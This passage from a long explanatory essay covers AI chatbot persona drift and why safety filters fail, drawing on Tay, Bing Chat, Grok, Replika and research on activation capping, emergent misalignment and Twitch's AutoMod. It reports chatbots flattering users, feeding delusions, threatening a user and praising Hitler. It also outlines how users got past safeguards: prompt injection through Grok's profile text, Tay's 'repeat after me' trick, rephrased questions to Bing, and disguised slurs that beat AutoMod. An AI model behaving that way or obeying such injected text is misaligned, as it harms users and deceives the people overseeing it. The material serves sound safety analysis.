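A fault in the weights is also harder for users to see. They can read a leaked prompt telling ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone, but they can't read a tendency to flatter in the weights and have to infer it from many replies. Still, OpenAI's account of the ratings signal is better supported than xAI's account of the instructions, because employees described the decision to reporters, whereas the public evidence for xAI's ablations is the company's own summary.

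But the instructions explain only part of what Grok did. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and a different model with the same instructions might have been blunt or rude without praising a genocide. The rest must have come from the threads, the search results or the model's weights, which determine what it writes when it imitates a person who enjoys causing offence. This fits well with Marks and colleagues' view of the model as an author, since an author given those instructions would choose a particular kind of character, and the internet has many unpleasant examples.

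An expert quoted in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* mostly blamed the model. She said a fix would probably require retraining it and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids". Musk seemed partly to agree. On 13 July, he complained that the internet contained a lot of left-wing writing, much less from the right, and little in between. That is a complaint about training data, which the statement on Grok's account two days earlier had not mentioned.

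Both sides can be right. If removing the three passages stopped the replies, the passages were a cause, but a model less inclined to antisemitism might have followed them harmlessly. Researchers could test this by giving several other models the same passages and hostile threads, though the answer would be rough because xAI has not released the complete old instructions.

GPT-4o's prompt and Grok's old instructions both told the model to match the people it was talking to. ChatGPT gave more reassurance to users who wanted it, and Grok responded to hostile threads on X with more hostility. Whoever wrote these lines probably wanted the chatbot to sound natural, and in most conversations the instruction would have done no harm. It is dangerous in the few conversations where the other person is deluded, despairing or hateful, and someone testing it on ordinary messages could easily miss the danger.

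### Grok since then

Several of Grok's later failures began with a user's request. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make nonconsensual images of others, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Masnick and Bode, of the blog Techdirt, recall that Musk at first joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini. He later warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". New Mexico has since sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports the state's allegations that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the defendants ignored staff warnings.

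Grok published the pictures it generated, whereas a private image generator could have made the same ones without posting them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on X, explains that Grok's replies appear in the same public thread as the request. So the victim could find the picture under her own post.

In August 2026, Grok posted messages that falsely accused Musk of a crime and called for him to be killed. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on an article in Futurism, explains that users had planted the claims in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat them. When someone asked about the accusation, Grok's reply blamed prompt injection, a trick in which text that a model is meant only to read acts as an instruction. Users had dictated many of Tay's worst tweets in a similar way, but the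 source was harder to spot with Grok because readers of the thread would not see the profile text unless they looked for it.

Grok's attitude to its owner, Elon Musk, has varied a good deal. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok criticised Musk for his friendliness with a Nazi on X. The same report recalls a period when Grok praised him absurdly, as a greater genius than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus. The difference could be persona drift, but it could also come from xAI's repeated changes to Grok's instructions and model, or from users, who can strongly influence a single reply.

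*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same scripted users, with stated political identities, into conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. With users who called themselves strongly liberal, Grok 3 took a position in 4% of its first replies and 56% of its third replies. Grok 4.3 took one in 34% of its first replies and 30% of its third. The average position in those third replies also moved from 9.2 to 3.9 on the paper's scale. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, conducted through xAI's developer API rather than the Grok account on X. Still, Grok 3 mostly took a position only after the user had pressed it, and Grok 4.3 did not follow that pattern, so a regular user of "Grok" could have met two quite different characters within five months.

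## Persona drift in the cases and in controlled experiments

A character can change through its context, its stored memory, fine-tuning, a developer's edit or a new model under the old name. The table gives the best-supported of these routes for each public episode. "Shown" means public evidence establishes both the change and its effect on the character. "Likely" means the evidence favours one explanation but doesn't rule out another, or that the explanation depends on a company's account that outsiders can't check.

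| Episode | Route of change | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, repeated lines | None: users dictated them | Likely | The trick's discovery fits the timeline, but only a small sample of tweets is public |
| Tay, other lines | Users, original data or staff edits | Unknown | Microsoft's logs are not public |
| Lee Luda | None: the software picked offensive stored messages | Likely | The regulator described the reply database |
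| Bing Chat, long conversations | Context | Likely | Replies grew repetitive, but no published test varied length alone |
| Bing Chat, threat to von Hagen | Context, through search results | Likely | The reply mentions his tweet, though the same tweets also drew mild answers |
| Neuro-sama, December 2022 | Possibly none | Unknown | The model and system prompt are secret |
| *Nothing, Forever* | New model, same character | Likely | The routine aired within hours of the switch |
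| Neuro-sama since 2023 | No established drift | Unknown | No study has measured its conduct over time |
| Replika, unwanted advances | Fine-tuning on ratings, or product design | Unknown | Luka's training records are not public |
| Replika, February 2023 | Developer's edit | Shown | Users everywhere lost the same feature within days |
| Character.AI, Sewell Setzer | Possibly context | Unknown | Only extracts are public |
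| Character.AI, PipSqueak 2 | New model, same characters | Likely | Complaints followed the new model |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Fine-tuning, partly on users' ratings | Shown | OpenAI and its employees described the training |
| Grok, May 2025 | Developer's edit | Likely | xAI did not publish the altered lines |
| Grok, July 2025 | Developer's edit, then context | Likely | xAI did not publish its tests, and some hateful replies came earlier |

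In both episodes marked "shown", the company later reversed at least part of the change, so each episode serves as a rough experiment. The table has no row for stored memory, although OpenAI said that memories worsened GPT-4o's flattery in some conversations. A companion's stored notes affect one user in private, so outsiders would rarely see memory causing drift even if it were common.

Laboratory experiments can separate the routes because researchers decide what changes and what stays fixed. Most of them study the context.

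### How researchers measure drift

The simplest method is to ask a character the same questions repeatedly. Researchers could ask Pim, the imaginary quiz host, what he thinks of contestants who get an easy question wrong, before the show and every ten minutes during it. Asking on air would add the question and answer to Pim's context, which might alter the rest of the show. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the context at a chosen moment, questioning the copy and then discarding it.

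The answers then need comparing. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between models, do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. If A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ the answer at turn t, and E the embedding, then:

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

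The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose Pim's first answer has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and his answer ten minutes later has (0.6, 0.8). Both are vectors of length 1, so the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the drift is 0.04. An hour later his answer has the embedding (0, 1). Its cosine with the first answer is 0.6, so the drift has grown to 0.4.

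This number measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a kinder Pim could score as high as a crueller one. Random sampling would also give an unchanged Pim a score above zero, because he would word his answer differently each time. Luo and Laban avoided that problem in their drift tests by making the models always choose the most probable token.

Some of the drift in the experiments also came from models confusing their own lines with their partner's. Labelling every line in a model's context as "self" or "partner" reduced drift, and human checkers no longer found one speaker mirroring the other. A stream with two AI characters, a human guest and a crowded chat has more speakers to label, so confusion between them is a plausible source of odd behaviour there.

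A character's description of itself can be a poor guide to how it acts. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested seven models and found that their descriptions of their own personas stayed steady, while the traits that observers could see faded over long conversations. Pim might keep calling himself cheerful while becoming dull. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), in which models played students with ADHD, found the same fading in unscripted conversations but little of it in scripted ones. A scripted test could therefore miss drift that a live audience would notice.

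Researchers with access to a model's internals can also measure its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a token. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Projecting a reply's activations onto that direction gives a number for how strongly the trait is present. Outsiders can do this with open models but not with the models behind Grok or Neuro-sama.

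### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used projection to measure how far a model had moved from its ordinary Assistant persona. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role, answering 240 questions under each of five system prompts. Another model judged which replies were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for those replies.

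They then found that the roles in all three models differed mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The ordinary Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis influenced behaviour by pushing a model along it. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. After a push away from the Assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) later built a similar axis but used it only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true direction of the Assistant. That caution seems right, since Lu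 and colleagues themselves doubt that a single straight line captures the whole persona.

To study drift, the researchers had a more advanced model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, covering five types of user with 20 topics each. The Assistant stayed within its usual range in coding and writing, but moved well outside that range when users worked through emotional problems or asked about the AI's self-awareness. This happened in all three models tested, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

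The result supports part of what people saw in Bing Chat. Roose asked the chatbot about its shadow self and its feelings, and the user who asked about lost memories led it to talk about its own existence. Both subjects resemble those that made the Assistant persona drift in the experiment. The argument about the year is harder to match to the experiment, because none of the four domains consisted of quarrels.

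The experiment also suggests why Bing became sensible when Roose asked about rakes. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In a separate test, Qwen began as a broker of illegal financial information and moved back towards the Assistant as the user asked for practical explanations. By the end it refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests.

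Some of the apparent effect of conversation length may therefore come from subject matter, since users tend to confess their love or ask about an AI's fears later in a conversation. But the two effects are hard to separate, because what a user says also depends on the conversation so far.

A model can move away from the Assistant persona without misbehaving. Lu and colleagues put Qwen into different roles and asked it harmful questions. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, and the risk rose with distance, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Neuro-sama's makers presumably want it to be far from a polite assistant, so distance alone would be a poor indicator of misbehaviour in a character like that.

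### Limiting activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum value for the projection onto the Assistant Axis and corrects the activations only when they fall below it. If h stands for a layer's activations, v for the axis and τ for the minimum, the rule is:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Suppose v has length 1 and the minimum is 5. A reply with a projection of 7 stays as it is, because 7 − 5 = 2 and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For a reply with a projection of 3, 3 − 5 = −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. The correction worked best when applied to several neighbouring layers at once, eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

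The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told a model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

It also changed some conversations where the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims and Llama recognised the distress. But a real user would have answered these calmer replies differently, so the replays don't show how the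 conversations would have ended.

These are among the closest experimental parallels to the harm that families alleged against Character.AI and to the delusions that some ChatGPT users developed. Comedian and pirate were among the roles least like Qwen's default Assistant, so holding a comic character to the Assistant's range would probably remove the comedy. To use the method on a public character like Pim, his owners would have to find the range in which he is still recognisable and limit him to that. The tests also covered only mid-sized open models without reasoning training, which are much less capable than the strongest systems now in use.

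### Drift during ordinary work

*ContextEcho* tests much longer conversations than the 15 turns that Lu and colleagues used. Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They tested 23 models from ten organisations on one of them, which had 1,242 user turns. At 12 points they interrupted a copy of the session with unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

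A typical model said it had no preferences after filler, but after the real session it might choose Python and explain why. A judging model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. The size of the drop varied widely even within one company. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0.83, while its Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a September 2026 extension, Opus 5 fell by 1.20 and GPT-6 barely fell at all.

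Lu and colleagues found that coding kept the Assistant persona steady, which seems to contradict these results. However, they measured models during coding, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model could behave like an assistant throughout a task and still answer such a question less cautiously. The two studies may also have measured different things, since Ding and colleagues could not reproduce their own scores by shifting a model's activations along the one axis they tested.

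Surprisingly, across the 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly after that. Parts of unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause was real work in general rather than one project's history. The software also compressed old conversation into summaries to save space, but the average change in drift across 169 such compressions was close to zero.

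This offers little support for the idea that a character gradually turns into a different one, and it suggests that a turn limit could come too late for some kinds of drift. However, Microsoft's limit cleared Bing's context completely at the end of each session, which is a stronger measure than summarising it. The timing of drift also differs between settings. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) counted departures from an assistant's function or boundaries in 449 sessions designed for older people's care. In five of six session types, they were rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle part of the session. In sessions on physical wellness, they rose from 3% of the assistant's turns to a peak of 38%.

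Ding and colleagues reminded the models that they were AIs without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a short, correctly formatted answer. This reminder, about 78 tokens long, returned scores almost to the maximum for nearly every model. But it practically supplied the answer to a question about favourite languages. Repeating the original instructions worked just as well on the questions, as did a reminder that did not mention the persona on new formatting tasks. Reminding a model of almost any rule may make it more careful for a while.

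The size of the drift also depends on which judge scores the answers. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of only 0.165 points. Judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was a drop or a rise, though they agreed on which models drifted more. Choosing Python is also not misconduct, so the study is better evidence that ordinary context changes a model's manner than that it makes a model dangerous.

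### Models talking to models

A long conversation contains a lot of the model's own writing. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns with no human taking part. When a model debated a copy of itself, it tended to end up writing in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these end points attractors, after the states towards which a physical system settles. The attractors appeared even when neither copy had a side to defend.

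When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the other's style. Ko and Geiping measured this shift on a scale where 0 means the model ended up with the style it would have had after debating a copy of itself, and 1 means it ended up with the style its partner would have had after debating its own copy. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, so Haiku kept much more of its own style. Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. GPT-4o mini and some other models made their partners more flattering.

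In an earlier example, Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other. Ko and Geiping recount that in more than 90% of these conversations, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols. In the debates, by contrast, models without assigned sides settled at different levels of support for the topic, so talking to itself doesn't inevitably make a model more extreme.

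Nearly all of Bing's last replies to Roose end with the same three questions, which looks like a conversation that has settled into such a state. But Roose kept trying to change the subject, which the copies in these experiments had no reason to do. *Nothing, Forever* is a closer match because its characters talked to one another. It failed within hours of a change of model. That fits slow drift less well than it fits the finding that a conversation's course depends on the model, though that finding comes from debates and the show was a comedy.

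### A persona that stops at the second turn

Early research on drift focused on the system prompt. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that copies of the model LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that the cause was "attention decay". A model uses attention to weight different parts of its context, and the system prompt receives a smaller share of that attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies in which several models also followed instructions less well in longer conversations.

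Attention decay would explain why Bing could still use the wording of its rules while declaring its love to Roose. If the rules were in its context but had less influence on its output, the model could repeat phrases from them without following the rules.

Software can also lose the instructions completely. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. Between conversations, the software sent Paul automatic messages, called heartbeats, prompting it to check for anything it needed to do. In February 2026, the user said hello after a series of heartbeats. The agent replied as if Paul were somebody else and said it had no direct access to Discord.

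Fraile Navarro traced the agent's loss of the Paul persona to a software fault: Paul's description was sent only on the first turn of a session. From the second turn on, the system prompt was 27,478 characters long instead of 44,654, while the conversation history stayed complete. Repetition had seemed the likely cause, so he first tested whether dozens of mechanical exchanges could make the agent lose the character. He reran such conversations, including the original one word for word, with the description in the system prompt throughout, and the agent remained Paul in all 46 tests.

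He reproduced the fault deliberately. When the software sent the description every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the description only once, 37 of 40 failed, including all ten that had only one heartbeat. More heartbeats did not make failure more common. In another 20 sessions without the description, the agent and a person first had a conversation full of references to Paul. None of those sessions failed, so such a conversation could keep the character going for a while after its instructions had gone.

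Users could easily miss the change. Telling the agent that it was mistaken restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered identified itself first as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme for this question after the original proved ambiguous, but the original also showed a large difference.

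A fault like this could explain some users' complaints that a Replika no longer remembered who it was, or that a companion bot's personality changed while the model version stayed the same. There is no evidence that Luka's software had this particular fault. If it did, the fault would count in the table as a developer's edit that the developer did not know about. Other people independently reported the same problem in agent software three months after Paul's failure, so it was not unique to him. The experiments used one model and compressed the heartbeats into a short time, so they don't show how a character fares after months of real use.

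### Fine-tuning and the toxic persona

Fine-tuning can change a model much more broadly than the training data suggests, as Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then examined the models' internals for the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

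They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened individual ones to see what each did. The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several other important features were related to sarcasm.

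This supports Marks and colleagues' account of why narrow training has broad effects. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning a model on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits.

The same feature also responded strongly to prompts that tell a model to adopt a rule-breaking persona. Instructions and training can therefore activate the same character, which makes it more believable that a few lines telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people could have produced something as extreme as MechaHitler. That remains a guess, because xAI has not published any study of Grok's activations during those hours.

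For a character like Pim, fine-tuned on popular clips, the proportion of bad examples would matter. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the proportion had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, before misbehaviour showed up in behavioural tests, so a developer who monitored the feature might get an early warning. Ordinary text written by people caused broad misbehaviour only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Most fine-tuning on real conversations is therefore probably less dangerous than these experiments might suggest.

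Wang and colleagues also produced broad misbehaviour by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind GPT-4o's flattery. This supports the idea that ratings can change a model's whole character, but flattery is a different fault from malice, and the experiment rewarded errors on purpose. The damage was easy to undo in a model that had learnt from insecure code, where training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%. Other faults may be harder to repair, and the researchers do not claim that light retraining would fix them all.

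### Real users, simulated users and crowds

Most of these conversation experiments used models in place of people. The best evidence from real users concerns those whom chatbots seem to have harmed. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported such harm, mostly in conversations with GPT-4o. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages.

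Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, or people who are already attached may talk longer and more romantically. The logs aren't enough to tell which. They also come from people who volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

A follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of length more directly. It gave newer models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users and had them write the next reply, then repeated some of the tests with more of the earlier conversation in the context. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had mentioned suicide 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Longer contexts also produced more delusional and romantic or friendly replies, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

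This experiment supports Microsoft's theory about long sessions better than anything Microsoft published, and it is even more relevant to companion bots. It varied the amount of history while keeping the user and the subject the same. But it did not include stored memory, and the models' replies did not carry over from one test to the next, because each new test went back to the original transcript.

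Simulated users allow a whole conversation to unfold, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on practical tasks, found the simulated ones too cooperative, too uniform and lacking realistic frustration. Such a user might follow a drifting model into a delusion when a real person would have objected or logged off. It is also unlikely to get angry about the date of a film or spend six hours provoking a chatbot for fun. Simulated users could therefore exaggerate some kinds of drift and miss others. But they are not always misleading. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which people and their simulated counterparts showed similar trends.

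None of these experiments tested a character talking with a crowd. Neuro-sama's consecutive replies may answer strangers who want different things. If the latest message matters as much as Lu and colleagues found, a varied chat could keep pulling a character back to its normal behaviour. The character could instead be pushed further away from it if everyone in the chat wanted the same outrage, or if the software favoured the most provocative messages.

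The experiments also don't test the effects of time or money. The longest coding sessions lasted hours, and the logs of harmed users cover months but are split into 4,761 separate conversations. No model in these studies had an audience that paid to be heard, as Neuro-sama does. Vedal could test the effect of payment by replaying a recorded chat to two copies of the character, replacing the paid messages with ordinary ones for one copy, and then asking both the same questions.

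## How the filters failed

Persona drift can explain why a model writes something vile, but the audience hears it only if no safeguard stops it. The developers in these cases relied on five main kinds of safeguard. Each can let barred content through or block something harmless, and tightening one usually means fewer misses but more false blocks.

### Five safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it misses | What it blocks wrongly | Example |
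|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Strings of letters | Hateful claims in ordinary words | Harmless uses of a listed word | Probably Tay's canned answers about Eric Garner |
| Moderation classifier | The wording of a message or reply, often on its own | Veiled contempt, and harm that depends on earlier messages | Frank discussion of a sensitive subject | *Nothing, Forever*, which aired Larry's routine without one |
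| System-prompt rules | Nothing: the model reads the rules | Replies in which other text outweighs the rules | Harmless questions close to a forbidden topic | Bing Chat's leaked rules |
| Turn limit | The number of turns | Misconduct in the first few turns | Long, harmless conversations | Bing Chat's five turns |
| Human with a mute control | The show as the audience hears it | Lines that end before the person reacts | Jokes that only seemed to be heading somewhere bad | Neuro-sama's moderators |

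The simplest safeguard is a word filter, which blocks any text containing a string from a forbidden list. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Matching only whole words avoids that mistake, but the filter still blocks a forbidden word whether it appears in an insult or a history lesson.

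A moderation classifier is a model that scores text for harm and blocks it at a score the developer chooses. It can detect contempt in polite words if it was trained on similar examples, but it can score only the text it receives. A classifier given only the character's last reply to Sewell Setzer would score it as harmless.

Rules in the system prompt are part of the model's instructions rather than a separate check, so anything that makes the model follow its instructions less closely also weakens the rules. Bing Chat used wording from its rules while breaking them, and xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic replies on the instructions Grok had been given.

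A turn limit ignores the words completely. Microsoft's limit would have interrupted someone planning a holiday as surely as it would have stopped Roose.

A person with a mute button can follow a joke and remember earlier parts of the show, but people react slowly and can't watch a show like *Nothing, Forever* around the clock. In May 2025, xAI promised to have staff watch for bad replies day and night, yet the instructions it blamed in July stayed live for 16 hours. Constant supervision also gets in the way of the show. Hu and Freeman quote a viewer who thought Vedal was sometimes "way too busy managing Neuro", and they argue that frequent manual control leaves less room for the conversations viewers come to see.

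### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that Twitch offers to streamers, holds back suspicious chat messages for a moderator to review. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well it recognises hate speech.

The audit tested only the messages that viewers type in chat. Twitch uses other tools to check a stream's sound and picture, so the audit's figures don't show how often Twitch would catch an AI performer's remark. The figures are still relevant to AI performers, because a chat message that passes the filter can enter the character's context.

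The researchers set up channels that only they could see. One bot posted messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back, along with the reason it gave. They took more than 107,000 comments, both hateful and harmless, from four research datasets and sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. In most tests they set the filters to maximum for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender.

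AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. The catch rate varied a lot between collections. It was 19% for real comments that every human rater had judged offensive, but only 6% to 7% for two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation. The highest rate, 41%, was for a collection that people had written to fool hate-speech classifiers, but AutoMod also blocked 41% of the harmless messages in that collection, so a block there gave a moderator no information about whether the message was hateful.

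AutoMod missed hateful messages mainly because it relied heavily on slurs to detect them. Nearly 90% of the messages it missed contained no profanity. Shukla and colleagues took 110 of the missed messages from one collection and replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then caught all 110.

The same dependence on particular words caused false blocks. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write sentences using them to teach or to support the people concerned. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context, but AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The sentences were deliberately hard cases, so the 16% is a better guide to harmless messages in general. In a separate comparison of filter levels, stricter settings improved the results by only about 1.1%.

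AutoMod also ignored the surrounding conversation. It caught the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the researchers sent the 100 alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

Seven general-purpose language models, given Twitch's guidelines and no special training, did better than AutoMod, each catching roughly 70% or more of the hateful messages. Using one of them to screen a busy chat would probably be slower and more expensive. Twitch may have improved AutoMod since the audit.

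The audit is relevant to a common remedy, adding a second filter. After the ban, *Nothing, Forever*'s team said it was looking for "an extra layer of redundancy", according to Shacknews' *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitch over transphobic jokes*. If two filters each miss 5% of barred lines independently, both will miss only one in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). But if both rely on detecting slurs, the second will add little, because they will miss mostly the same lines, probably including Larry's slur-free routine.

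### Checking speech before the audience hears it

A live performer's filter has to act before the words are spoken, because speech can't be withdrawn. A text chatbot can remove a reply after displaying it, as Bing did in its conversation with Roose.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a filter needs the complete reply, a developer can either send the reply before the check finishes and risk exposing people to harmful content, or hold it and keep everyone waiting. A delay of a few seconds can ruin a joke, though it matters little in a search engine.

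A compromise is to check the words while the voice is speaking. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, describes software that checks the transcript every 100 characters by default and cuts the voice off if it finds a violation. Because a model usually writes faster than a voice can speak, the check can often stop a line before anyone hears it. At an ordinary pace, 100 characters take about seven seconds to say. If the model writes them in one second, the filter has about six seconds to stop a barred phrase at the end, but a barred word at the beginning may already have gone out.

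Another approach is to predict where a sentence is going. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a filter called StreamGuard to do this. They took the opening of a reply, had four language models write four possible endings each, and used another model to score the completed replies for harm from 0 to 1. The average is the target that StreamGuard learns to predict:

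risk = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 endings score 1 and the other 4 score 0, the risk is 0.75. Once trained, StreamGuard estimates the risk from the opening alone, without generating any endings.

The researchers also tried training it on the worst or the mildest ending instead of the average. They tested each version on 813 unsafe replies, and separately on harmless replies with similar wording.

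| Training target | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | Harmless look-alikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst ending | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average of endings | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Mildest ending | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Suppose Pim, the imaginary quiz host, produces ten barred lines a night and 200 harmless lines that sound risky. The version trained on averages would miss about one barred line every two nights and wrongly block nine harmless ones every night. Switching to the worst-ending version would stop one more barred line about every nine nights but block four or five more harmless lines each night, or roughly 40 extra false blocks for each extra catch. Pim's numbers would differ in practice, since the tests used written benchmark replies rather than comedy.

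"On time" is also a generous standard for speech, because it means only that the filter reacted by the end of the sentence that a person or automated system had labelled unsafe. If the voice kept pace with the text, the audience could have heard nearly all of that sentence.

The delay now comes mainly from waiting for enough words to judge, rather than from computing speed. The filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, far too short for a listener to notice. Li and colleagues' filter reached an accuracy score above 0.95 out of 1 after seeing, on average, the first 18% of a reply, but a short spoken line may be half over before its meaning is clear. The developer can choose how many harmful tokens must appear before this filter stops a reply. Waiting for more tokens reduces false alarms but lets more of a harmful reply through.

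### Strict filters and entertaining characters

The harm done by wrongly blocking a line depends on the character. A Replika that answered affection with "let's change the subject" seemed to reject its user. When Neuro-sama's voice says "filtered", viewers often laugh, even if the blocked line was harmless. Vedal can therefore use a stricter filter than a companion app can, at least until the interruptions become tedious.

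A strict filter could still make Neuro-sama dull. Many fans came for its unpredictability, and jokes often work by coming close to a forbidden subject without reaching it. A filter that blocks anything near such subjects would remove those jokes along with the offensive ones. It would also stop the character from answering a sincere question about racism or the Holocaust, much as AutoMod blocked sentences that defended the groups it was meant to protect.

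An entertaining character also attracts people who want to test it. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 45% of fans described Neuro-sama as a program with unknown limits to be tested and explored. Most of that testing may be harmless, but it keeps exposing the filter to unusual inputs. A developer who loosens the filter to please these viewers also loosens it for anyone who wants a clip of the character saying something hateful.

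### Attacks, accidents and apparent workarounds

People use "filter evasion" to describe three things that need different evidence. A user may try to get banned content past the filter, banned content may get through without anyone trying, or the character may seem to be getting around its own filter.

Users' attempts to get around filters are the easiest to establish, because their messages show what they were doing. People used Tay's "repeat after me" function to dictate abuse, and Roose got a list of destructive acts past Bing's filter by rephrasing a question. Disguised wording also got past AutoMod. When Shukla and colleagues altered 50 sensitive phrases without changing their meaning, AutoMod's detection rate fell from 100% to 4% for some kinds of alteration, though it still caught most disguised versions of a few very common slurs. Developers and researchers now routinely attack safeguards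 to find such gaps before other people do.

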